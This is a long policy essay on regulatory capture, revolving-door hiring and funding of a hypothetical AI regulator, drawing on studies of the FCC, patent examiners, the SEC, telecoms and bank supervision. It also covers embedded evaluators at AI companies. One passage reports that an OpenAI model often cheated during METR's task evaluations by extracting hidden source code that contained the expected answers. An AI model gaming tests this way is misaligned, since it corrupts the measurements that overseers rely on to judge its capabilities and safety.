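Some of the oldest evidence comes from votes at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. William Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to vote in the industry's favour. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of commissioners' jobs before and after office found that an industry background did little to explain their votes. Cohen did find that commissioners who went on to industry jobs shifted somewhat towards the industry in their final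 year.

Economists disagree somewhat about what these two studies found. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites both as evidence that the FCC had no pro-industry bias. Neither study is strong evidence, because the FCC had only seven members at a time in those years and party loyalty also affected their votes. Votes may also be the wrong measure, since a company doesn't need favourable votes if its problems never reach the agenda. A study of commissioners' public statements, which NewsLab summarises, found that the revolving door affected which topics they talked about.

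Patent examiners provide much better evidence. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and the US patent office recruits most of them straight from university. Some leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

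Tabakovic and Wollmann adjusted for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success, because good firms might both file good applications and attract good examiners. The office also assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

Other patterns in patent examiners' decisions are hard to explain without job prospects. Examiners who later joined firms were also lenient to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, and to firms near their old university, where many of them would end up working. This leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near their old universities. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions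 were weaker.

This can happen without a secret deal, since an examiner might just avoid annoying people she hopes to work with. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone don't justify restricting which jobs examiners take later. A ban might put off talented applicants, and the hope of a better job might make examiners work harder.

*From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026), the best recent study on this side, followed 1,053 federal prosecutors in 16 districts who handled cases against 1,588 corporate defendants between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these prosecutors, 460 later went into private practice. Pay is a good reason to move, since a prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while a partner with a share in a top firm's profits earns about $1.9 million.

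Miller and Curry estimate that a company had a 37% chance of a lenient result when the prosecutor later left for private practice, compared with 30% for other prosecutors. They count a result as lenient if the company avoided both a trial and a guilty plea, for example by agreeing to reforms in return for the prosecutor dropping the charges. Fines were also about $28,500 smaller in cases handled by prosecutors who later left, a small amount for a large company. The pattern was clearest when the company was defended by a big law firm, the most likely future employer.

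This study found a difference between two groups but does not establish what caused it. Prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random, and a prosecutor who always thought companies deserved a second chance may be more comfortable joining a firm that defends them. Miller and Curry adjusted for experience, law school and type of case, but could not adjust for prosecutors' private opinions.

### Evidence of toughness

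deHaan and colleagues found a different result at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

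The lawyers who left had won higher damages in the cases that involved damages, but otherwise looked much like their colleagues. The difference was larger among those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm in the upper quarter for specialisation had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The specialist firms apparently wanted people who were good at winning. In a smaller sample of lawyers who had come from private firms, the ties they brought into office made no visible difference.

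There were a few signs of leniency. Some results were weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and among those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. These are the lawyers a firm might most plausibly hire for their connections.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss any case a lawyer had quietly dropped before then. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which are hard to drop, and found no extra leniency in them. This offers some reassurance, but the evidence is indirect.

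Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied the same agency in another way and found leniency. Their study relies on a US rule that bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving. For most staff, "senior" means having basic pay above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so an official can avoid the restriction by keeping her pay just below it. Using payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, the researchers found a suspicious cluster of salaries just under the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each.

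The SEC was exempt from the threshold rule until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. Once the rule applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose job prospects outside the agency had just worsened, brought more enforcement actions. This is probably the best evidence that a restriction can change behaviour in office, because the researchers could compare people before and after a change in the law. It is also consistent with the earlier study, because a lawyer could start fewer cases than she should and still fight hard in the ones she starts.

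Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, followed the full careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and industry issued more regulation and enforced it more strictly than their peers who did not. This doesn't show that the prospect of an industry job made them strict, because ambition may explain both their job moves and their strictness. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that moving between government and industry always makes regulators weak.

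### Which of these jobs resembles an adjudicator's

Officials seem most likely to be lenient when they decide alone, out of public view, and deal repeatedly with firms that might hire them. Patent examiners meet all of these conditions. The cover sheet of each decision lists both the examiner and the law firm, and supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' work without much scrutiny. Officials are more likely to be tough when their work is public and employers can judge its quality, as when an SEC lawyer wins a large case against the firm that later hires her.

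Like an examiner, a technical adjudicator is a specialist in a field with few employers. Like the SEC lawyer, she does her most important work in public, and she also sits with a judge and can be overruled by a court. Leniency is therefore more likely in a private meeting, where she might agree to narrow a request for logs or settle for a promise of better testing next time, than in the final ruling on whether Larkfield's tests were adequate. The regulator should have at least two members approve such private decisions and should publish the reasons.

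*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) similarly argues that legal restrictions should depend on the agency a person leaves and the role she takes up. A former adjudicator who joins Larkfield to design tests is using her technical skill, whereas one who joins to manage its relations with the regulator is mostly selling access.

### Competition and AI officials

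Many staff of competition agencies leave for industry. *The Revolving Door in Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, a report by the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, used public-records requests to trace people who had left the two federal antitrust agencies. More than 60% had gone to big corporate law firms, companies that grow through mergers, or economic consultancies. This shows how common the move is, but not what these people did in office.

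In *Two Cheers for the Revolving Door*, Calkins and Straus (2025) call the revolving door at the Federal Trade Commission inevitable and in many ways beneficial, but think the rules on later jobs could be tougher. They find it striking how many commissioners leave for corporate law firms without having come from one, and a rule that screened people only on appointment would miss these commissioners.

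AI companies are hiring officials too. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who used to run AI safety work at the American centre that tests advanced models, joined the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees OpenAI's business. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he remains a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department and will stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including tests of its models.

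As reported, that promise doesn't cover work on OpenAI's competitors, whose test results could also matter to a company he helps to oversee. There is no sign that he favoured anyone. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warns that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He says he joined to help strengthen the company's oversight of safety, which a permanent ban on such moves would also have prevented.

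No study appears to have tested whether AI officials' job prospects affect their decisions. Few AI regulators have yet decided enough cases for such a study.

### From the FCC to Comcast

In January 2011 the FCC voted four to one to let Comcast, the largest American cable company, take control of the broadcaster NBC Universal. Meredith Attwell Baker, a commissioner who voted in favour, complained in March that the review had taken too long. In May she announced that she was leaving to become a senior lobbyist for the merged business.

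Baker said that she had not taken part in any FCC vote since the job discussions began, and that nobody at either company had approached her about work before then. The merger would have passed without her vote. But a viewer who opposed it could not tell whether she had been hoping for such an offer in January, and she could not prove otherwise even if she was honest.

The New Republic's *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (2011) pointed out how little the rules restrained Baker. She could not lobby the FCC for two years, but she could immediately lobby the members of Congress who supervised it. The same article gives an example of a move that benefited the public, though it looks just as awkward as Baker's. In 1971 the young telephone company MCI hired Kenneth Cox, a former commissioner who had voted in its favour. His knowledge of the bureaucracy helped MCI supply evidence for the lawsuit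 that eventually broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly.

### From India's telecom regulator to the prime minister's office

The next job may also be in government. Under India's telecom law, a former chair of the regulator, TRAI, could never again work for the central or a state government. In May 2014 the incoming prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted Nripendra Misra, TRAI's chair from 2006 to 2009, as his principal secretary, one of the most powerful posts in the Indian civil service. Within days of taking office, the government issued an ordinance to allow the appointment, and Parliament passed an amendment in July.

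The amended law replaced the lifetime ban with a two-year period in which a former chair or full-time member needs the central government's approval to take a government job or join a telecom company. The government said the change brought TRAI into line with other regulators, while opponents objected to rewriting a law for one man.

Treating the job as a reward for Misra's decisions at TRAI would be unfair, because he had left five years earlier and a rival party had been in power while he was there. The lifetime ban was also excessive, since it would have stopped a former member from teaching at a state university or running a public testing laboratory.

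But the new rule lets the government, a frequent party to telecom disputes, decide which departing members may take a well-paid job straight away. This gives it something to offer the members who hear its cases. An AI law should give that power to an independent committee that publishes its reasons. It should also bar former members for a year or two from posts that ministers can appoint people to, but let them work at universities and public institutes.

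### What each kind of restriction does

A lifetime ban on working on the same case is the easiest rule to defend. American law already permanently bars a former official from representing a private client before the government in a specific matter she worked on, as PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains. This barely limits her career, because no single case is likely to make up much of her future work. But it also does little to change her incentives, since Larkfield could hire her for something else.

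The American rules mainly restrict contact with officials, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* also describes. A senior former official may not contact her old agency for a year, but during that time she can still advise a colleague who does. The ban is a real constraint on a lawyer whose value lies in her contacts but a weak one on an engineer, because Larkfield would mostly want the engineer's private advice. An AI law should therefore bar former adjudicators from privately advising on their old cases as well as from appearing in them.

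A ban on working anywhere in the industry goes much further. Limiting the ban to companies an engineer has judged sounds fairer, but she could still go easy on Larkfield to build a reputation among its competitors for being reasonable. Patent examiners were lenient even to firms that only might have hired them. In a field with three leading companies, she will probably have judged all of them within five years, so the narrower ban would cover them anyway.

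How long a ban should last is mostly guesswork. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research on SEC staff who review companies' filings. It suggests that professional loyalties may last longer and extend further than the usual bans of one or two years allow for. But a ban long enough to outlast every loyalty would end an engineer's career in the field.

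Requiring officials to disclose job talks is the least burdensome restriction. American ethics rules require officials to stay out of matters affecting a company while they negotiate a job with it, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. An AI law could put part of the duty on companies by forbidding them to approach a panel member while they have a case open, and fining them if they do. Companies are easier to fine than departing engineers, and their recruiters keep records. The main argument for also banning jobs after office is that a panel member may hope for a job without discussing it with anyone, which leaves nothing to disclose.

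Any restriction a legislature chooses should depend on a person's role rather than salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff, like the federal officials, kept their pay below the threshold after a 2007 law introduced a similar one. If the rule covers everyone who votes on cases, nobody can avoid it by taking a smaller pay rise.

### The price of a two-year ban

Suppose an AI company pays an engineer €450,000 a year and a tribunal offers her €100,000. Taking the job means giving up €350,000 a year, or €1.75 million over a five-year term. If the law then bars her from working for AI companies for two years after her term without compensation, and she teaches at a university for €100,000 a year, she loses another €700,000, raising her total loss by 40% to €2.45 million.

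Other candidates would face very different losses. The table assumes that the young tester would otherwise have stayed at her public institute for five years, earning what the tribunal pays, before joining a company.

| Candidate | Lost during the term | Lost during the ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer who wants to go back | €1.75 million | €0.7 million | €2.45 million |
| Company engineer who will retire afterwards | €1.75 million | €0 | €1.75 million |
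| Young tester at a public institute who plans to join a company later | €0 | €0.7 million | €0.7 million |
| Professor who will return to university | €0 | €0 | €0 |

An engineer willing to give up to €2 million for the job would apply only if there were no ban. Professors, people close to retirement and those who have already made a fortune from company shares would still apply. Some would be excellent, but a tribunal made up only of such people could easily lack anyone who had recently tested a leading company's model.

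The ban is also hard on young testers, for whom it is the only drawback of taking the job. Discouraging them from taking it has some benefit, because they may be the people most tempted to please a future employer, but they may also be the ones who best understand the latest tests.

The true cost to the company engineer could be higher than €0.7 million. By the end of the ban she will have been away from building models for seven years, and an AI company may offer her less than it would have when her term ended. But money she loses in six years should count for less than money she loses now.

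Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect on recruitment. In their model, doubling the one-year American restriction would reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by only 0.13% and would reduce leniency by 0.5%. Abolishing it would increase recruitment by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. But they modelled a ban on contact, which most federal employees can avoid by keeping their pay down. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a full ban on jobs for people whose pay would more than quadruple if they left. They also suspect that better internal supervision would do more than a longer ban.

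Bans can also affect when people leave. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes research on American state politicians suggesting that such laws may discourage candidates and encourage incumbents to stay longer. A fixed single term would prevent an adjudicator from staying on, but not from resigning early to start the ban period before her knowledge goes out of date.

### Paying people to wait

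The regulator could pay the engineer for the time she has to wait. Suppose a tribunal has five technical members on staggered five-year terms, so that one leaves each year. With a two-year ban, two former members will always be waiting. Compensating both in full, at €350,000 a year each, would cost €700,000 a year, more than the €500,000 the tribunal pays its five serving engineers. Paying half would cost €350,000 a year and leave each former member €350,000 worse off over the two years.

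Former members of the European Commission can receive an allowance of between 40% and 65% of their old salary for up to two years. This works reasonably well for politicians, whose official salaries are high. But for the engineer, an allowance of half a €100,000 salary would cover only a seventh of the income lost each year.

Voters may dislike paying someone €350,000 not to join Larkfield, but €700,000 is less than 5% of a €15 million fine, and a single lenient decision could cost the public far more. The tribunal could instead spend the same money on raising all five members' salaries by €140,000. That would make the job more attractive from the start, but the raise would also go to professors who lose nothing by waiting. Payment afterwards is better targeted, and the tribunal can stop it if the former member breaks the rules.

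A one-year paid ban would be a reasonable compromise for members who vote on cases. It would cost the tribunal €350,000 a year at full compensation. The law could combine it with a two-year ban on contacting the regulator and a lifetime ban on working on old cases, including behind the scenes. Investigators who decide which cases to drop should face similar rules, because the SEC evidence suggests that leniency may go unnoticed in those decisions. Advisers without a vote could face only the lifetime ban.

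The evidence for the paid year is thin, since nobody has shown that a ban on jobs after office makes technical adjudicators decide differently. Its most certain benefit is that a ruling in Larkfield's favour looks more credible if the engineer who wrote it cannot start work there the following month. To find out whether it does more, the regulator could randomly assign cases to members without a conflict of interest and publish their votes and later jobs. In ten years' time, researchers could then test whether members had favoured the companies that later hired them.

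## Reducing dependence on companies for information and money

Suppose the engineers hearing Larkfield's case own no AI shares, have never worked for an AI company and plan to teach when their terms end. They may still come to share Larkfield's view of the case. Larkfield has the model and the logs. It helped pay for the workshops where specialists agreed what a good test looks like, and it gives free computing to several laboratories that could check its results. The engineers probably know some of its staff from university. None of this breaks the rules on shares, recusal or later jobs, so a regulator can still be captured even if its members have no conflicts of interest.

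### How companies shape what a regulator knows

A regulator that receives only a summary of Larkfield's tests has to trust the choices behind it, which can greatly change the results. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long a person would need (METR 2026). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable. A regulator who saw only one of them could not tell how much it depended on how METR counted cheating.

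Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the large technology companies supplying it have their own interests. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how companies influence policy in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often, with invented examples from Larkfield's case.

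| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What Larkfield might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promote its own tests as the industry standard |
| Advocacy | 13 | Send lobbyists to meet officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Give free computing to laboratories that study its preferred tests |
| Control of information | 9 | Share results but withhold the logs |
| Status | 7 | Send a famous scientist to explain why the critics are out of date |
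| Influence on the media | 7 | Brief journalists that the case is holding back progress |

Agenda-setting by companies is a problem for a body of technical adjudicators. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, because they hold most of the figures. An expert panel would give them a good place to do that. It could spend two days on whether Larkfield should have made 60 attempts instead of 50, without asking why nobody let the model run for longer. The same staffer thought that extra technical staff sometimes make congressional offices less likely to support the strictest rules. Industry influence could explain this, but so could technical staff knowing which rules wouldn't work.

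Research funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind because, according to the staffer, companies can support people who already hold convenient views. If Larkfield gives computing power to a professor who has always thought three weeks of testing was enough, her declaration of interests will list the gift, and she can truthfully say that it did not influence her. But she will publish more than a colleague who did not receive computing power, and the panel will read more papers that agree with Larkfield.

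Shared culture is harder to document. None of the interviewees suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry, as the legal scholar James Kwak thinks financial regulators did with finance. But the conditions for a shared culture exist. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

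The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as influence that leads to an outcome against the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. Some researchers have since become less cautious, and a 2026 paper is titled *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Like the interviews, the paper records influence but doesn't measure its effect on regulators' decisions.

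### Measuring influence in telecoms

Telecom regulators offer better evidence because they set prices, which researchers can compare. When a customer of a new telephone company calls someone on the old monopoly's network, the new company pays the old one an interconnection rate. A high rate protects the old company from competition.

Economists who built the European Union Regulatory Institutions database, which records how national telecom regulators developed, found that these rates were higher where the state owned the old company. The difference was smaller where the regulator was better protected from the government. Countries that kept their telephone companies in state hands may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that ministers intervened. But it is what one would expect if ministers were protecting an investment. A government that bought a stake in Larkfield would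 have a similar reason to want a lenient ruling.

A company can still influence a regulator that is protected from ministers. Later research on listed European utilities found that privately controlled companies tended to borrow more when an independent agency regulated them, and that companies with more debt then got higher regulated prices. The companies may have borrowed strategically, because a regulator is reluctant to set a price that could bankrupt the local electricity supplier. Conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's members would not stop an AI company from trying something similar by persuading hospitals and ministries to rely on its model before the regulator has ruled on its safety.

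*Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?* (de Figueiredo and Edwards, 2005) found that campaign contributions from rival telephone companies had a significant effect on the decisions of state regulators in the United States. Earlier American studies found that new companies paid more to lease parts of existing networks in states where voters elected the regulators, although elections may make regulators more accountable to the public.

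An AI regulator sets no prices, so it would have to create its own measure of how much it depends on companies for information. It could record whether the decisive evidence in each case came from the company, the regulator's own tests or somebody else. Suppose that after 40 cases companies had won 18 of the 20 that rested on their own evidence and only 10 of the other 20. The difference might be due to dependence, or it might arise only because the regulator runs its own tests when it is already suspicious. The regulator could check by testing a few cases chosen at random.

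### Taxes, levies and fines

Funding the regulator from general taxation keeps companies' money out of it but lets the government quietly punish it. A minister who dislikes a ruling against Larkfield can leave the budget unchanged while the number of cases doubles. Tax funding also makes the regulator compete with schools and hospitals for money, which partly explains why public AI bodies have so little to spend on testers.

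An industry levy makes companies pay for their own supervision, but the regulator can come to depend on a few large payers. America's Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from savings banks, which could switch to another regulator by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the Office's revenue in the years before the bank failed in 2008. A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, yet the Office had not forced it to improve. The Office had little incentive to be strict with a bank whose fees it needed, though that may not have been the only reason.

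An AI law can avoid much of this problem if it gives companies no choice of regulator and the legislature fixes the total levy for several years. If the total is €60 million and three companies share it equally, each pays €20 million. If Larkfield stops selling in the country, the other two pay €30 million each and the regulator loses no income. They will complain, but they will have no reason to think the regulator needs Larkfield to stay.

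A levy based on profit could miss some of the largest AI developers, so turnover would be a better basis. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss can pay nothing. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the decisions stand while the Commission corrected the mistake.

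Fines are the worst source of funding for a regulator. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received a fee only if he convicted them. Adjudicators whose salaries depend on fines would have a similar interest in finding Larkfield guilty. The regulator's income would also fall if companies obeyed the law. Fines should therefore go to the treasury, and a levy with a fixed total should pay for the regulator.

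### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside AI companies, with access that most regulators lack. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can redact some information.

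The first results came out on 5 November. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which shows that it was free to contradict its host on an important question.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

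In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders can tell whether an evaluator is competent only if they can see the evidence behind its conclusions. Otherwise, companies can choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. A regulator can solve this by letting a few cleared staff read the unredacted evidence, since adjudicators who see only the conclusions can judge them no better than the public can.

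On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

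Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs. It also approves the individual staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and it sends the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

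*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, reports that Apollo, which looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

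Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator should not treat it as an independent check.

Evaluators' funding varies widely. Anthropic directly funds its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, and that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. A fixed levy could provide such funding.

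METR has traditionally relied on donations and taken no fees from the developers it evaluates, although some have given it free computing power. In the six months to August 2026, it secured about $71 million in commitments, more than the EU AI Office's starting budget. Donations reduce its dependence on AI companies, but donors can also have interests in AI, so METR should name its large donors.

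### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which suggests that the arrangement has some value. But Gyges is right about authority, as the table shows.

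| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | US federal bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Company's agreement | Company's agreement | Law |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Held by the examiner's agency |
| Company's control over publication | Can redact | Can request redactions | None |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Redacted report | Usually nothing |

The AI evaluators do better in the last row. American bank examiners' ratings are confidential, so outsiders rarely find out whether an examiner was too lenient until a bank gets into trouble. But METR warned in June that, under an earlier arrangement, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

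Research on banks suggests that examiners learn more by working on site but can also become deferential. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) found that after an on-site inspection, Portuguese banks were about 20% less likely to keep refinancing companies that were barely surviving. But these inspectors only visited, and the risk to independence is probably greater for examiners who stay.

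In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues stationed at banks had become too deferential, and one claimed to have seen "the capture set in" within three weeks. The internal review drew on a small number of interviews, so it cannot show how common the problem was. But the staff who described the problem had seen it happen, and their jobs gave them little reason to exaggerate.

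An AI regulator should therefore place investigators inside companies but keep adjudicators out. An investigator who spends six months at Larkfield may find a test that everyone else missed, but the adjudicator who decides what it means should be someone who has not worked closely with Larkfield's engineers.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

A legal power to demand access is the most important remedy, because it obliges companies to give access they could otherwise refuse. The EU's AI Office already has this power for general-purpose models. The regulator needs to be able to get raw logs as well as reports, and to interview staff without the company's approval. The main drawback is that a regulator holding Larkfield's logs becomes a target for thieves. Even METR, a specialist evaluator, reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to some public models, though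 it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Reading the most sensitive material on Larkfield's premises is safer, provided that Larkfield cannot monitor what the investigators look at.

Public computing capacity would let the regulator run its own tests. Giving Larkfield's model 500 attempts of 48 hours each, at €20 an hour, would cost €480,000. If the model broke in 2% of them, as it did in Larkfield's 50 attempts, the regulator could conclude that the true rate is probably below about 3.4%. Larkfield's smaller test can only show that it is probably below about 9%. More importantly, the regulator would learn what happens in long runs. It would still need access to the model, and if it tests through Larkfield's servers, Larkfield may be able to see the questions. The regulator could run the most sensitive tests on a copy of the model in a secure public facility, but developers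 will resist handing one over.

Rotation keeps investigators from growing too close to one company. Good evidence shows that the choice of examiner matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. An investigator who needs six months to learn how Larkfield works spends a sixth of a three-year posting learning, or a tenth of a five-year one. Four-year postings, with each replacement starting before the current investigator leaves, are a reasonable compromise, but a small regulator may not have enough staff for the overlap.

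Rival expert submissions would give the panel an alternative to Larkfield's account. Inviting comments won't achieve this, because companies can afford to write more of them. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined about 1,700 comments on 30 American federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted. The regulator should therefore pay for criticism. Two outside experts working 25 days each at €2,000 a day would cost €100,000 a case. One could try to show that the tests were inadequate, and the other could check the first one's work. Larkfield must be able to answer both. The panel should commission this work only when the outcome depends on disputed tests, because it would waste money in a routine case.

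Publishing contact logs would be much cheaper. The regulator would list every meeting and call with a company, who attended and what it was about. Campaigners used similar records to establish that 77% of registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission figures in 2023 were with industry, a number that Wei and colleagues cite. This doesn't prove that any official gave in to industry, but officials can use such records to see whom they have not been listening to.

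A log also has drawbacks. Some engineers at Larkfield will stop calling the regulator with awkward facts if their employer can read about the call, so whistleblowers need an exemption. Other conversations will move to conferences and dinners, so the rule should cover discussion of a pending case wherever it takes place. The regulator should also be able to delay an entry that would reveal an investigation.

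## Running hearings and court review

Suppose the outside researchers send their results to the regulator in January. Investigators spend the spring and summer examining Larkfield's logs, then formally accuse the company of inadequate testing. In November a panel of one judge and two engineers hears the case and can impose a fine of €30 million. If Larkfield loses, its lawyers will go to court and look first for mistakes in how the panel ran the case, such as never giving Larkfield the chance to answer a document. A judge can recognize that kind of mistake without being able to follow the logs.

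### Keeping investigators away from the decision

In 2007 Italy's stock market regulator, Consob, fined two companies linked to Fiat's controlling family and three people who worked with them over a misleading press release. One Consob office made the accusation, another proposed the penalties and the commissioners decided. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that Consob was not impartial because everyone involved worked under the same chairman. A court could have put this right by rehearing the case in full. The appeal court in Turin had the power to do so but sat in private, so the European Court found a breach of the right to a fair hearing.

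American constitutional law is less strict. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge him, because there was no evidence that its members had prejudged the case.

The case against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, shows how awkward such an arrangement can be. According to SCOTUSblog, SEC staff investigated him for two years and then presented their case to the commissioners in private. The commissioners approved the prosecution, and the SEC praised its merits in a press release the same day. Years later the commission, whose members had changed, upheld the finding against him. In 2022 the SEC admitted that enforcement staff had been able to open memos advising the commissioners on his case. It dropped 42 other pending cases in 2023 after a wider review of such lapses. An AI regulator therefore needs to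 separate its computer files as well as its staff, and to send Larkfield everything it sends the panel.

### What the engineers already know

Technical members may know relevant facts that nobody has put in evidence. In *Fox v P.G. Wellfair* (1981), the owners of some badly built flats took the builder to arbitration. The builder was in liquidation and did not take part, so nobody contradicted the owners' experts. But the arbitrator, who knew a lot about building, privately disagreed with them and awarded only a small part of the claim. England's Court of Appeal set the award aside. An expert may use her knowledge to understand the evidence but not to secretly supply evidence for one side.

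The same rule applies to a regulator's members. Ohio's utilities commission ordered a telephone company to refund about $13 million to its subscribers. The commissioners had valued the company's property partly from price trends they had looked up themselves and never shown to the company. The US Supreme Court reversed the order in *Ohio Bell v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), calling the procedure "condemnation without trial".

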